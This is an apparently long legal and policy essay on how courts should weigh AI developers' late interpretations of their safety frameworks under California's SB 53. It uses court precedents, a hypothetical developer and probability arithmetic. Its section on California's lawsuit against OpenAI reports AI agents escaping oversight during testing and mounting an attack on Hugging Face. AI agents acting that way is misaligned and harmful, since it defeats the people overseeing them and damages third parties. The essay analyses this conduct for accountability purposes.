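A Georgia jury convicted Timothy Foster, who is black, of murdering an elderly white woman and sentenced him to death in 1987. The jury was all white because the prosecutors had removed all four remaining black candidates. Prosecutors can remove a set number of candidates without proving them unsuitable, but in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court had held that they may not remove anyone because of race. Foster's prosecutors gave long lists of other reasons, and the Georgia courts accepted them.

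In 2006, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open records law. Someone had highlighted the names of the black candidates in green on copies of the jury list, with a key explaining the color. Another page listed six "definite NO's", the first five of them black candidates. An investigator for the prosecution had also ranked the black candidates against one another in case it had to accept one.

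The Supreme Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Chief Justice Roberts compared the prosecutors' reasons with their treatment of white prospective jurors. The prosecutors said they had removed Marilyn Garrett, who was 34, partly because she was divorced and too close to Foster's age. But they did not remove eight white candidates under 36, or three of the four divorced white candidates. The lead prosecutor had also told the trial judge that Garrett was on a "questionable" list and that he had decided to remove her at the last minute, but his file listed her as a definite no.

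His explanation for removing another candidate, Eddie Hood, changed. At first he said his only real concern was that Hood had a son about Foster's age. He later emphasized Hood's membership in the Church of Christ, which he said opposed the death penalty, but a note in the file recorded that the church left the matter to its members.

Roberts's comparison suggests checking whether a developer applied the same reading to its earlier models. Those models need to be covered by the same framework wording, at the same capability level and with comparable safeguards. If Tarn had required new outside tests for three Level 3 models when it had plenty of time, and dropped that requirement only when a competitor was about to launch, the committee would need to explain the difference. The company's use of a word elsewhere also matters. If Tarn had always counted limited previews as deployments when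 deciding whether to publish a system card, its August argument would look like an exception made for one lawsuit.

This comparison was not possible for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, but later models can be used to test OpenAI's February reading. That reading would be more credible if OpenAI applied its safeguards against misalignment as soon as it found that a High model had long-range autonomy, even when the safeguards were burdensome.

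Internal notes can show whether the people involved described the rule in private as the company now does in public. An email from Tarn's chief engineer in May saying "we still owe the framework a new outside test" would conflict with the committee's memo. One such email would not prove that the committee agreed, and staff often write loosely. In *Foster*, the Court gave weight to some notes even though nobody had established who wrote them, because they came from the prosecution's own file and were consistent with its conduct.

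### A reading that nobody mentioned before

Georgia also offered a late explanation in *Foster*. It told the Supreme Court that the prosecutors had marked the black candidates' names only because *Batson* was new and they expected to have to defend their choices. Roberts replied that the state had never made this argument in nearly 30 years of litigation, and that it "reeks of afterthought".

The absence of an interpretation from earlier documents suggests that it was invented later only if the people writing them had a reason to mention it. A company does not need to define "deploy" in every memo, so the absence of Tarn's "limited preview" reading from its January emails would mean little. Its absence from the May memo is stronger evidence, because the committee was discussing the sentence at issue and wanted to explain why it could release the model without a new test. If the members had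 thought the sentence did not apply to a preview, they would probably have written that first.

### What a false explanation permits a court to infer

Employment cases contain the most developed rules about what follows when a stated reason is false. In 1995, a toilet seat manufacturer fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, saying he had kept inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that the manager behind his dismissal had told him he was "too damn old" for the work. A jury found age discrimination, but an appeals court threw out the verdict.

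The Supreme Court unanimously restored the jury's verdict in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that once an employee has made a basic case of discrimination, a jury that disbelieves the employer's explanation may infer that the employer was covering up discrimination. The employer knows its own reasons best, so a false explanation makes discrimination more likely to be the real reason. The Court had held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that the jury does not have to draw this inference. O'Connor added that the inference would be unreasonable if, for example, the record conclusively revealed some other lawful reason.

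California's Supreme Court also held, in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), that a lie about the reason for a dismissal does not by itself prove discrimination, because an employer might lie to hide a reason that is foolish or embarrassing but lawful.

In these cases, the employee must prove the employer's motive. SB 53 does not appear to require the state to prove a bad motive when it charges a developer with breaching its framework, so *Reeves* helps the state less with that charge. If a judge finds that Tarn's committee never held the reading it now claims, the judge may infer that the committee knew it was breaking the rule, or that it never considered the rule. Either conclusion would weaken Tarn's good-faith defense of its system card and could increase the penalty. Neither would prove that the framework required a new test, because Tarn could have complied and still lied about its thinking.

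### Dating a document

In September 2010, Judy Wolf, a compliance officer at the brokerage firm Wells Fargo Advisors, reviewed trades that a broker had made in Burger King securities before a takeover of the company. She closed the review without finding a problem. The SEC accused the broker of insider trading in 2012. That December, Wolf added to her log entry so that the 2010 review looked more thorough, and Wells Fargo gave the altered log to the SEC. Metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, exposed the late change. Wolf first denied making the change, then admitted it.

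Wells Fargo paid $5 million in 2014 to settle charges that included giving the SEC the altered document. An administrative law judge dismissed the SEC's separate case against Wolf in August 2015. He found that she had altered the log, but thought a sanction would not serve the public interest and warned against treating compliance staff as easy targets. The metadata proved when Wolf wrote the extra text, but not whether she had considered those points in 2010 and failed to write them down.

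A developer's systems may hold better evidence than a log that one person can edit. Many companies write memos in shared documents that save every version, and their servers record who opens a file. A company can also obtain a trusted timestamp. Its software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The software sends the hash, but not the file, to an outside service, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. Anyone with the file can later recalculate the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

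| Evidence | What it can prove about Tarn's May memo | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | When each sentence entered the document, and from whose account | Whether someone had drafted the sentence elsewhere earlier |
| Access log | That a committee member's account opened the memo before the vote | Whether the member read the sentence or agreed with it |
| Trusted timestamp | That a file with exactly this text existed by a certain time | Who wrote it, who saw it, and whether the reading guided the decision |

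A dishonest company could mislead investigators with a genuine timestamp. Suppose Tarn wrote two memos on May 20, one for each reading of the sentence, timestamped both, and later produced only the convenient one. An investigator could guard against this by asking the service for a list of everything Tarn had submitted that month. The list would contain only hashes, not text, but Tarn would have to explain the second hash.

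Ordinary metadata is easier to misread. Copying a file to another computer can give it a new creation date, and a person who controls a computer can reset its clock. Companies also delete logs on a schedule, so a log from May could be missing only because Tarn keeps logs for 90 days. The gap is more suspicious if Tarn deleted the log after learning of the complaint.

### Reasons contrived at the time

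An authentic, correctly dated memo can still give a false account. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He wrote that the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Ross gave this reason when he acted, so it was not a post hoc rationalization.

But documents that emerged during the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office in early 2017, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. They tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office before the Attorney General's staff agreed to help. When the Census Bureau then offered a way to produce the data without the question, the Justice Department declined to discuss the proposal.

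In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Roberts and four other justices held that the Voting Rights Act explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the agency. Roberts wrote that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He accepted that officials may arrive with policy preferences, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. But the stated reason did not match what Ross and his staff had done. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation.

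Tarn's May memo could have the same defect. Suppose emails from April showed that the chief executive had promised customers the model by May 24 and told the committee to "find a way to make the old test count". The memo would still predate the accusation, but it would be poor evidence of what the members believed. An investigator could ask whether they had considered any answer that would have delayed the release. Wanting a particular answer does not prove dishonesty, because companies regularly ask whether a rule allows what they want to do, and sometimes it does. OpenAI had a commercial motive in February 2026, because GPT-5.3-Codex was part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding, as Fortune reported. That motive existed before the system card, so the card's date does not rule out that the motive influenced it.

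### How an enforcer gets the record

Foster's lawyers needed an open records law and almost 20 years to get the file that won his case. Such laws do not cover a private company's internal papers, so an Attorney General depends mainly on subpoenas and employees to get them.

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is specific enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. If a company refuses, the state must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Once the state sues, it can also question the company's witnesses under oath.

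A useful subpoena to Tarn would cover drafts of the disputed sentence, every version of the May memo, messages among committee members, and the files on earlier models. It should specify electronic originals, because printed or scanned copies lose the metadata. Understanding those files takes technical staff. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the California Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

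Other states may look for the same records. Alabama's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 for documents about its safety controls, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI answered several states separately, investigators would have more chances to notice a change in its explanation.

California could compare the account a developer gives after an accident with the risk summary the developer sent the state a few months before. Developers already send these summaries, so the state needs no subpoena to get them.

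Employees can tell an investigator which documents to ask for, or that a memo is missing. SB 53 requires large developers to give the employees it protects a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company, to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who used this channel in May to object to Tarn's reading would leave a dated record that management knew of the stricter reading. Employees' documents are usually better evidence than their recollections, which can be biased. Someone who lost an argument, for example, may remember the committee as more dishonest than it was.

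### Advice from lawyers

The state may be unable to see the most revealing discussion of an ambiguous sentence, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover a company lawyer's communications with employees at any level, but it does not protect the underlying facts. Tarn could refuse to produce an employee's letter to its lawyers about the filter test, but the employee would still have to testify about when the test took place and which model the evaluator used.

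In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could not order a company to hand over its lawyer's opinion letter, even for a private review of which parts were privileged. California's Evidence Code also forbids a judge or jury to draw any inference from a party's use of the privilege. If Tarn withheld a lawyer's analysis from May, the court could not assume that the analysis was unfavorable.

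The privilege does not cover a business decision merely because a lawyer took part in it. Approving a release is ordinary company business, so the committee's memo would not become privileged just because Tarn's general counsel attended the meeting or received a copy. Companies sometimes route sensitive discussions through lawyers to keep them secret. A developer that does this with every reading of its framework could end up with no record it is willing to show a court.

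A company that uses its lawyers' advice as a defense gives up the privilege for that advice. If Tarn defended its good faith by saying that counsel had approved the reading in May, the state could see what counsel had written and what Tarn had told counsel. Without this rule, Tarn could reveal a helpful email and hide counsel's warnings.

Courts disagree about whether a company waives attorney-client privilege when it claims good faith without mentioning lawyers. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York held that if a defendant testified that he thought his conduct was lawful, he could be questioned about his conversations with his lawyers. California's waiver rule is narrower. In *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), the state's Supreme Court held that a utility did not waive the privilege by arguing that its decisions about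 a contract were reasonable, because it was not relying on its lawyers' advice. Tarn's committee could therefore probably testify in a California court about its own understanding of the framework and still keep counsel's analysis private.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by having the committee write its own short statement of the reading, separate from any legal advice. The developer could then use the statement in its defense while keeping the lawyers' candid assessment of the risks confidential.

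### People v. OpenAI

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how much evidence an enforcer may lack. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Department of Justice's complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

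The state claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but it did not build the case on SB 53. The complaint's opening account of OpenAI's conduct does not mention that act or identify the policies. SB 53 could in principle still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

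The state may have preferred the broader laws because they offer the remedies it is seeking, which are court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, restitution and the surrender of profits. SB 53 punishes a framework violation with a civil penalty. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. A claim that OpenAI misled the public also requires less interpretation, because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances with what happened in its test environment and may not have to establish what any sentence of a safety framework meant.

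The internal policies remain relevant as evidence because if OpenAI promised careful monitoring while its staff knew it was not following its monitoring rules, the promise was probably misleading. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. Investigators would want to know when the researchers first raised the problem, who heard them, and whether anyone replied that the policies did not require such monitoring. A reply from before July would be a contemporaneous reading of the policies, while one that OpenAI first gave after the attack would deserve more suspicion.

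The state appears to have received little that could answer those questions. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI did produce redacted external messages, which can show what the company told other people but seldom what its staff thought a policy required. NPR adds that the state accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would close off the other main route to the internal record.

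According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A similar conflict between private and public accounts discredited the prosecutors in *Foster*. The gap here could be innocent if OpenAI used a broader definition for the state or was still investigating the other cases. OpenAI's internal list of incidents, showing when staff classified each one, would help distinguish these explanations from concealment.

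OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he described the company's response to the attack as extensive and transparent, citing technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. Pusateri disputes the charge of secrecy and the fairness of suing one company, but he doesn't say how OpenAI interprets the policies it allegedly broke. If OpenAI later defends itself with an interpretation of those policies, the state can ask for the drafts, messages and earlier test approvals that would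 show whether anyone at the company had read them that way before July.

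## Whether only a recorded reading should count

An investigator may search all of a developer's files and find no sign that anyone had thought about the disputed sentence before the accusation. A court could then refuse to hear the developer's new reading, or hear it and decide what it is worth. The argument for refusing runs as follows:

1. The developer writes the framework, applies it to its own models and defends its own compliance.
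2. An accusation gives the developer a motive to adopt whichever reading clears it.
3. A record made at the time of the decision is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.
4. Making such a record costs little.
5. A reading that the developer did not record should therefore not count.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this rule for AI safety frameworks, though several people have proposed duties that would create more records. The first four claims are mostly true, and they are reasons to be suspicious of a late reading but not to ignore it.

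### The argument, step by step

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI companies' voluntary commitments much as the first step does, finding that the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. SB 53 has partly changed this. The Attorney General can now sue, and a judge makes the final decision on what the framework means, so Tarn, the hypothetical developer, is no longer the only one judging its conduct.

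However, few readings will ever reach a judge. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits for some systems, but lawmakers removed them (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). In most cases the developer's own reading will therefore be final. That is a good reason to make developers write their readings down, but a weaker reason to stop a judge from hearing an argument in the rare case that goes to court, because the developer no longer controls the answer there.

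The second step seems to assume that developers have no reason to distort the text's meaning until somebody accuses them. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Tarn's safety committee was under the same kind of pressure in May.

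An accusation gives a developer information it can use in choosing a reading. In May the committee had to settle on a reading without knowing which sentence critics would pick or what an investigation would find, and it might have had to apply the same reading to the next model. By August, Tarn's lawyers knew the charge and the facts, and could look for a reading that fitted both. The second step is sound if it means that an accusation makes it much easier to tailor a reading.

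The third step is right about what the committee believed, though not necessarily about what the framework means. The people who write a record also choose what to leave out of it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' published accounts of their changes. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these, the account either omitted the change or mentioned it without its direction or substance. This was true of 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the figures don't measure intent. The accounts were also public announcements, and developers might be franker in an internal memo. Still, the findings are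 a reason not to treat a developer's own record as neutral just because it is old.

Even a selective record is much easier to check than a recollection that changes with each retelling. Zhu could find the omissions because the accounts were fixed and the frameworks were available for comparison.

How much work recording takes depends on how much the developer has to record. Zhu counted 69 separate commitments in one version of Anthropic's policy and 41 in the first version of OpenAI's. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A developer that tried to write down its reading of every commitment at each decision would have little time for other work.

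But a developer only needs to record a reading when it has noticed that a sentence could forbid what it is about to do. For OpenAI in February 2026, that would have meant writing a paragraph about one row of a table. Skipping the paragraph can also make more work for other people later. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that key commitments may be open to interpretation. If no internal document clarifies them, an outside reviewer may need a lot of time to work out what they require, or may report that it cannot tell whether the company complied. Recording a reading therefore takes little effort, but it is only possible once someone has noticed the ambiguity.

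The conclusion in the fifth step does not follow from the other four, because a late reading can still be the correct one.

Supporters of exclusion have a better argument in deterrence. If courts refuse to hear unrecorded readings, developers will soon learn to record them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a similar duty for federal agencies, which, when they act, must document the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and their reasons. But agencies know about this duty in advance, and SB 53 doesn't impose one on developers. Even if lawmakers created one, a separate fine for a missing record would deter developers just as well, without requiring a court to misread the framework.

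### What others have proposed

Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to proposing a duty to record. They want a named person to answer for every consequential decision about an AI system, and a record that exists before anyone acts on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. They ask AI companies to begin voluntarily, with contracts and legislation to come later.

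They discuss decisions in general, so they do not address how to read a framework. But a dispute about the text would show up in the record whenever someone raised it as a challenge. They also insist that the challenge come before the company acts. If the company writes down the dissent only afterward, the record shows that someone heard the objection, but too late for it to change what the company did.

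*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, recommends safety cases, which would fit the problem better. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would typically prepare one before a major decision and have an independent party review it. They could also use it to explain how they had followed the more subjective parts of their framework. Tarn could hardly explain that without stating how it read "the safeguards that apply to it".

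An outside reviewer could produce a similar record. Homewood and colleagues discuss the option of translating the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. To write the list, someone has to decide what every sentence of the framework requires, so a list written before a dispute is a dated reading of the whole document. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews, though not necessarily in this form.

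Anthropic's own legislative proposals would create less useful evidence. In 2025 Anthropic proposed that companies confirm before deployment that they had implemented their frameworks, certify that they had complied, and keep copies of the frameworks for at least five years. A certificate shows that the company claimed to comply on a certain date, but not how it had read an ambiguous sentence.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would make the developer's reading matter less. Government examiners would check whether each developer was following its framework, and each developer would name an officer responsible for it. Any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate would halt development or deployment until it was resolved. ARI wrote this rule for disputes about safeguards, but it could also work for disputes about wording. Tarn would gain little from a clever argument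 in August if it could not sell the model while examiners considered the argument. However, a mistaken objection could halt a release that complied with the framework, so the examiners would have to work quickly and dismiss weak objections early.

### Five possible rules

A court or legislature that wanted to do something about late readings could choose among at least five rules.

1. Exclusion: the developer may defend a decision only with a reading that it recorded before the accusation and no later than a few days after the decision.
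2. Open hearing: the court hears every reading. A recorded reading may get some extra weight when the court decides what the text means, while an unrecorded one is only as persuasive as the argument for it.
3. Presumption: the court assumes that the developer invented an unrecorded reading after the accusation, and disregards it unless the developer proves that it probably held the reading when it made the decision.
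4. Binding record: the developer may not defend a decision with a more lenient reading than the one it recorded. If it recorded none, the court interprets the text for itself.
5. Penalty only: the court decides what the text means without considering when the developer formed its reading. Timing matters only to fault, meaning whether the developer spoke in good faith and how large any penalty should be.

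The state could argue for any reading under all five. A court could also let the binding record protect the developer, so that Tarn would be safe whenever it had followed its own memo, but that would amount to deference. If the presumption applied only to what the developer believed, and the court still considered the argument on its merits, the result would be nearly the same as under the penalty-only rule.

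### Six test cases

The rules give different results in cases that differ only slightly from Tarn's. In its framework, Tarn promises that before it deploys a Level 3 model, "an outside evaluator will test the safeguards that apply to it". In each case below, the state says that Tarn broke this promise.

- No record, but a favorable text: the committee wrote only "release approved". In August, Tarn's lawyers find a definition in the framework's glossary under which a sale to fewer than 500 customers is not a deployment.
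- An implausible record: the committee wrote that Tarn's own security staff counted as "an outside evaluator" because they worked in a different building.
- A written dissent: an engineer objected before the release that the framework required a new test. The committee replied in writing that the old test was enough, and explained why.
- An urgent decision: on a Saturday night, Tarn learns that criminals have found a way around the filter on a model it already sells. It releases a repaired version three hours later without an outside test. The committee agrees by phone that a repair is not a new deployment, but nobody writes this down.
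- An unforeseen question: Tarn sells a product in which ten models work together. Each is below Level 3, but the group performs at Level 3, and nobody had asked whether ten models could count as "a Level 3 model".
- A record stricter than the text: the committee wrote that the framework required two outside evaluators. Only one tested the filter.

| Case | Exclusion | Open hearing | Presumption | Binding record | Penalty only |
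|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record, favorable text | Tarn loses | Tarn wins | Tarn loses | Tarn wins | Tarn wins |
| Implausible record | Tarn loses | Tarn loses | Tarn loses | Tarn loses | Tarn loses, and the memo does little to reduce the penalty |
| Written dissent | The court considers the committee's reading | The court considers it and may give it extra weight | The court considers it | Tarn cannot argue for anything more lenient | The text decides, and the written reply is evidence of good faith |
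| Urgent decision | Tarn loses | The text decides | The text decides if Tarn can prove what was said on the phone | The text decides | The text decides, and the urgency reduces any penalty |
| Unforeseen question | Only the state can offer a reading | The text decides | Only the state can offer a reading | The text decides | The text decides, and Tarn's fault is probably slight |
| Record stricter than the text | Tarn loses | Tarn wins | Tarn probably loses | Tarn loses | Tarn wins |

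The glossary case is the hardest for supporters of exclusion to defend. A judge who read the whole framework might find the definition without Tarn's help, but would then have to ignore a passage of the document at issue because the committee had overlooked it in May. Tarn also loses under the presumption, because it did not hold the reading in May and so cannot show that it did.

All five rules give the same answer on the implausible record, so that case is no reason to choose one over another. But it shows the danger of letting the binding record protect developers, because a memo would then be enough to make Tarn's own staff count as outsiders.

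In the dissent case, the objection proves only that the committee knew about the stricter view. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether the company answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic, and that seems the right test of fault. If the committee had never replied, Tarn could not defend the release under the exclusion rule, even if its reading was plainly correct. Under the penalty-only rule, Tarn could still win on the text, but it would have a poor case for leniency if it lost.

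A rule that depends on written records is hard to apply to urgent decisions. A few days' grace would help a committee that wrote its reading down on Monday, but not one that moved on to the next problem and forgot. The presumption works better here than excluding unrecorded readings, because Tarn could rely on call logs, chat messages and the people who took part in the call.

In the case of the ten models, the presumption leads the court to find, correctly, that Tarn thought of its reading after the accusation. That finding has no bearing on the dispute, because the state also thought of its reading after the accusation. The question had not occurred to anyone earlier, so the court has no reason to consider one side's new reading and disregard the other's.

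The last case matters most for how developers would behave. Tarn followed its published sentence but not its own stricter reading of it. Under three of the rules, Tarn would probably lose because its committee had recorded that stricter reading, and the next committee would learn to record the loosest reading it could defend. SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to comply with its framework, and Tarn complied. Someone could still fairly object that a company that thinks it needs two evaluators and uses one has shown contempt for its own rules, and this is a good reason for outsiders to trust Tarn less.

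The penalty-only rule fits SB 53 best as the act now stands. Under it, whether there was a breach depends on the text, and the record serves as evidence of what the developer believed. An open hearing would usually lead to the same result. The two differ when the text supports both readings about equally, because the extra weight given to a recorded reading could then decide the outcome. A memo written to get a model released on time hardly deserves that weight. Giving a recorded reading extra weight is easier to justify if the developer recorded it before knowing which answer it would want, for instance when it adopted the framework and had no Level 3 model to sell.

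### How much a missing record should count

Even under the penalty-only rule, a court has to decide how much the lack of a record should lower its confidence that the developer held a reading. That depends on how often developers write down the readings they hold. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates.

Suppose the other evidence, such as consistent testimony and past practice, makes a judge 60 percent confident that Tarn's committee really held the reading it now claims. Suppose also that developers record 80 percent of the readings they genuinely hold, and that 5 percent of invented readings appear to have a record, perhaps because someone backdated a file. Out of 100 such disputes, 60 would involve a genuine reading, 12 of them without a record, and 40 would involve an invented reading, 38 of them without a record. Only 12 of the 50 disputes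 without a record would therefore involve a genuine reading, so if Tarn has no record, the judge's confidence should fall from 60 percent to 24 percent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

(0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.24

Now suppose that developers record only 30 percent of their genuine readings, and change nothing else.

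| Out of 100 disputes | Genuine readings recorded 80% of the time | Genuine readings recorded 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a record | 48 | 18 |
| Genuine, no record | 12 | 42 |
| Invented, with an apparent record | 2 | 2 |
| Invented, no record | 38 | 38 |
| Chance that a reading is genuine if it has no record | 24% | About 53% |
| Chance that a reading is genuine if it has a record | 96% | 90% |

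The missing record now lowers the judge's confidence only from 60 percent to about 53 percent. If most honest developers write nothing down, a judge should expect to find no record whether or not the developer is honest. A record that does exist is still strong evidence at either rate.

A duty to record readings justifies a larger discount because it moves developers from the right-hand column toward the left. Once they know they must write down their reading of an ambiguous requirement or face a penalty, more of the honest ones will do it, and a missing record becomes harder to explain innocently. If the duty raised the recording rate to 95 percent, a missing record would leave the judge only about 7 percent confident. But the duty has to exist before the decision. A rule adopted in July could not have changed what Tarn's committee wrote in May, so it cannot make the gap in the May file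 more suspicious.

The source of the duty matters less. A statute would work, and so would a rule from New York's new AI office, if the office's power to make rules extends that far. A promise in the developer's own framework should have a similar effect, at least if the developer's staff usually kept it.

The same arithmetic counts against the presumption rule under current law. Suppose a judge must be more than 50 percent confident that Tarn held a reading before accepting that it did. At the 30 percent recording rate, an unrecorded reading is still slightly more likely to be genuine than invented, so a court that presumed invention would be presuming the less likely explanation. At the 80 percent rate, invention is more likely, and it is reasonable to expect the developer to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

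Strong evidence of another kind can outweigh a missing record. If the judge had started at 90 percent, perhaps because Tarn had applied the same reading to three earlier models somewhat to its own disadvantage, a missing record at the 80 percent rate would still leave the judge about 65 percent confident.

The recording rate also varies from sentence to sentence. It is low for a meaning that everyone takes for granted and high for a point like Tarn's "limited preview" argument, which the committee had good reason to mention in its memo.

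None of these percentages is the chance that a reading is correct. A judge could be 24 percent confident that the committee held the reading in May but 90 percent confident that it is what the framework means. Under the penalty-only rule, Tarn would then win on the release.

### Effects on what developers write

Any rule that gives records legal importance will change them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organizations keep on their algorithmic systems. They found tension between what organizations wanted for themselves and what outsiders demanded, and some employees resisted the record-keeping. They argue that record-keeping duties reshape the work itself, as people adjust to them and may try to get around them. A safety committee might likewise have lawyers draft a standard paragraph for each release, or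 record several readings so that one would fit whatever accusation it later faced.

That kind of paperwork would make records less valuable. In the earlier example, developers record 80 percent of genuine readings. If defensive memos meant that 25 percent of invented readings also appeared to have a record, a reading with a record would be genuine only about 83 percent of the time, down from 96 percent. A missing record would still count heavily against a reading, which would then be genuine about 29 percent of the time. A court could discourage these memos by giving no credit to any that list several readings without choosing one.

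Frank records are also risky for the companies that keep them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that under well-established product liability law, a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what it knew or could have foreseen. Homewood and colleagues write that a review showing that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. They also expect some employees to withhold information from outside reviewers because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. A committee member who thinks the stricter reading is probably right therefore has good reason to say so privately and keep it out of the minutes.

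Two changes might help. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor see the names of people who challenged a decision but keep them out of the public summary, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. A court could still order the company to hand over the full record, so courts would also need to reward candor. If they penalized a company less for a memo that admits doubt and explains the choice than for one that hides the doubt, lawyers would have a reason to let their clients write candid memos. The exclusion rule offers no such reward, because a company can satisfy it by merely stating the convenient reading.

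Counting only recorded readings would also favor companies with good paperwork over companies with good safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the published documents, acknowledges a similar bias in its own method, which could score a company with strong practices and thin documents below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. The companies covered by SB 53's framework duty can't cite the cost of a compliance department as an excuse, though, because the duty applies only to very large companies.

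A developer could also avoid recording its readings by writing a vaguer framework. A framework that promises only that the committee will "consider appropriate testing" leaves hardly anything to interpret. The same 2025 assessment accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regards that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

Frameworks were already moving in this direction. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu considered material, 75 percent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Developers repeatedly took numbers out of their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with substantial acceleration "from historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened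 its capability levels. The share of weakening changes was 78 percent in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent in later ones. There were too few revisions to show that the law had any effect, but nothing in them suggests that it made the trend worse. A rule that made developers lose whenever they had failed to record a reading would give them a new reason to be vague, and SB 53 would do little to stop them. ARI complains that a company could satisfy the act with a framework that promises essentially nothing.

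Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make as it implements the act. Zhu suggests a narrower remedy, requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work. The list would also help with disputes about meaning, because a developer that had deleted a number and reported the change as a weakening could not easily claim later that the wording had always been that loose.

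Keeping records benefits developers mainly by protecting them from being judged in hindsight. If hackers used Tarn's model to shut down a hospital, a memo explaining why the old test had seemed sufficient would let a court judge the decision as it looked before the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, after a serious failure, a public review examine whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings. The company could then use its record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Without that assurance, they warn, decision-makers behave like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

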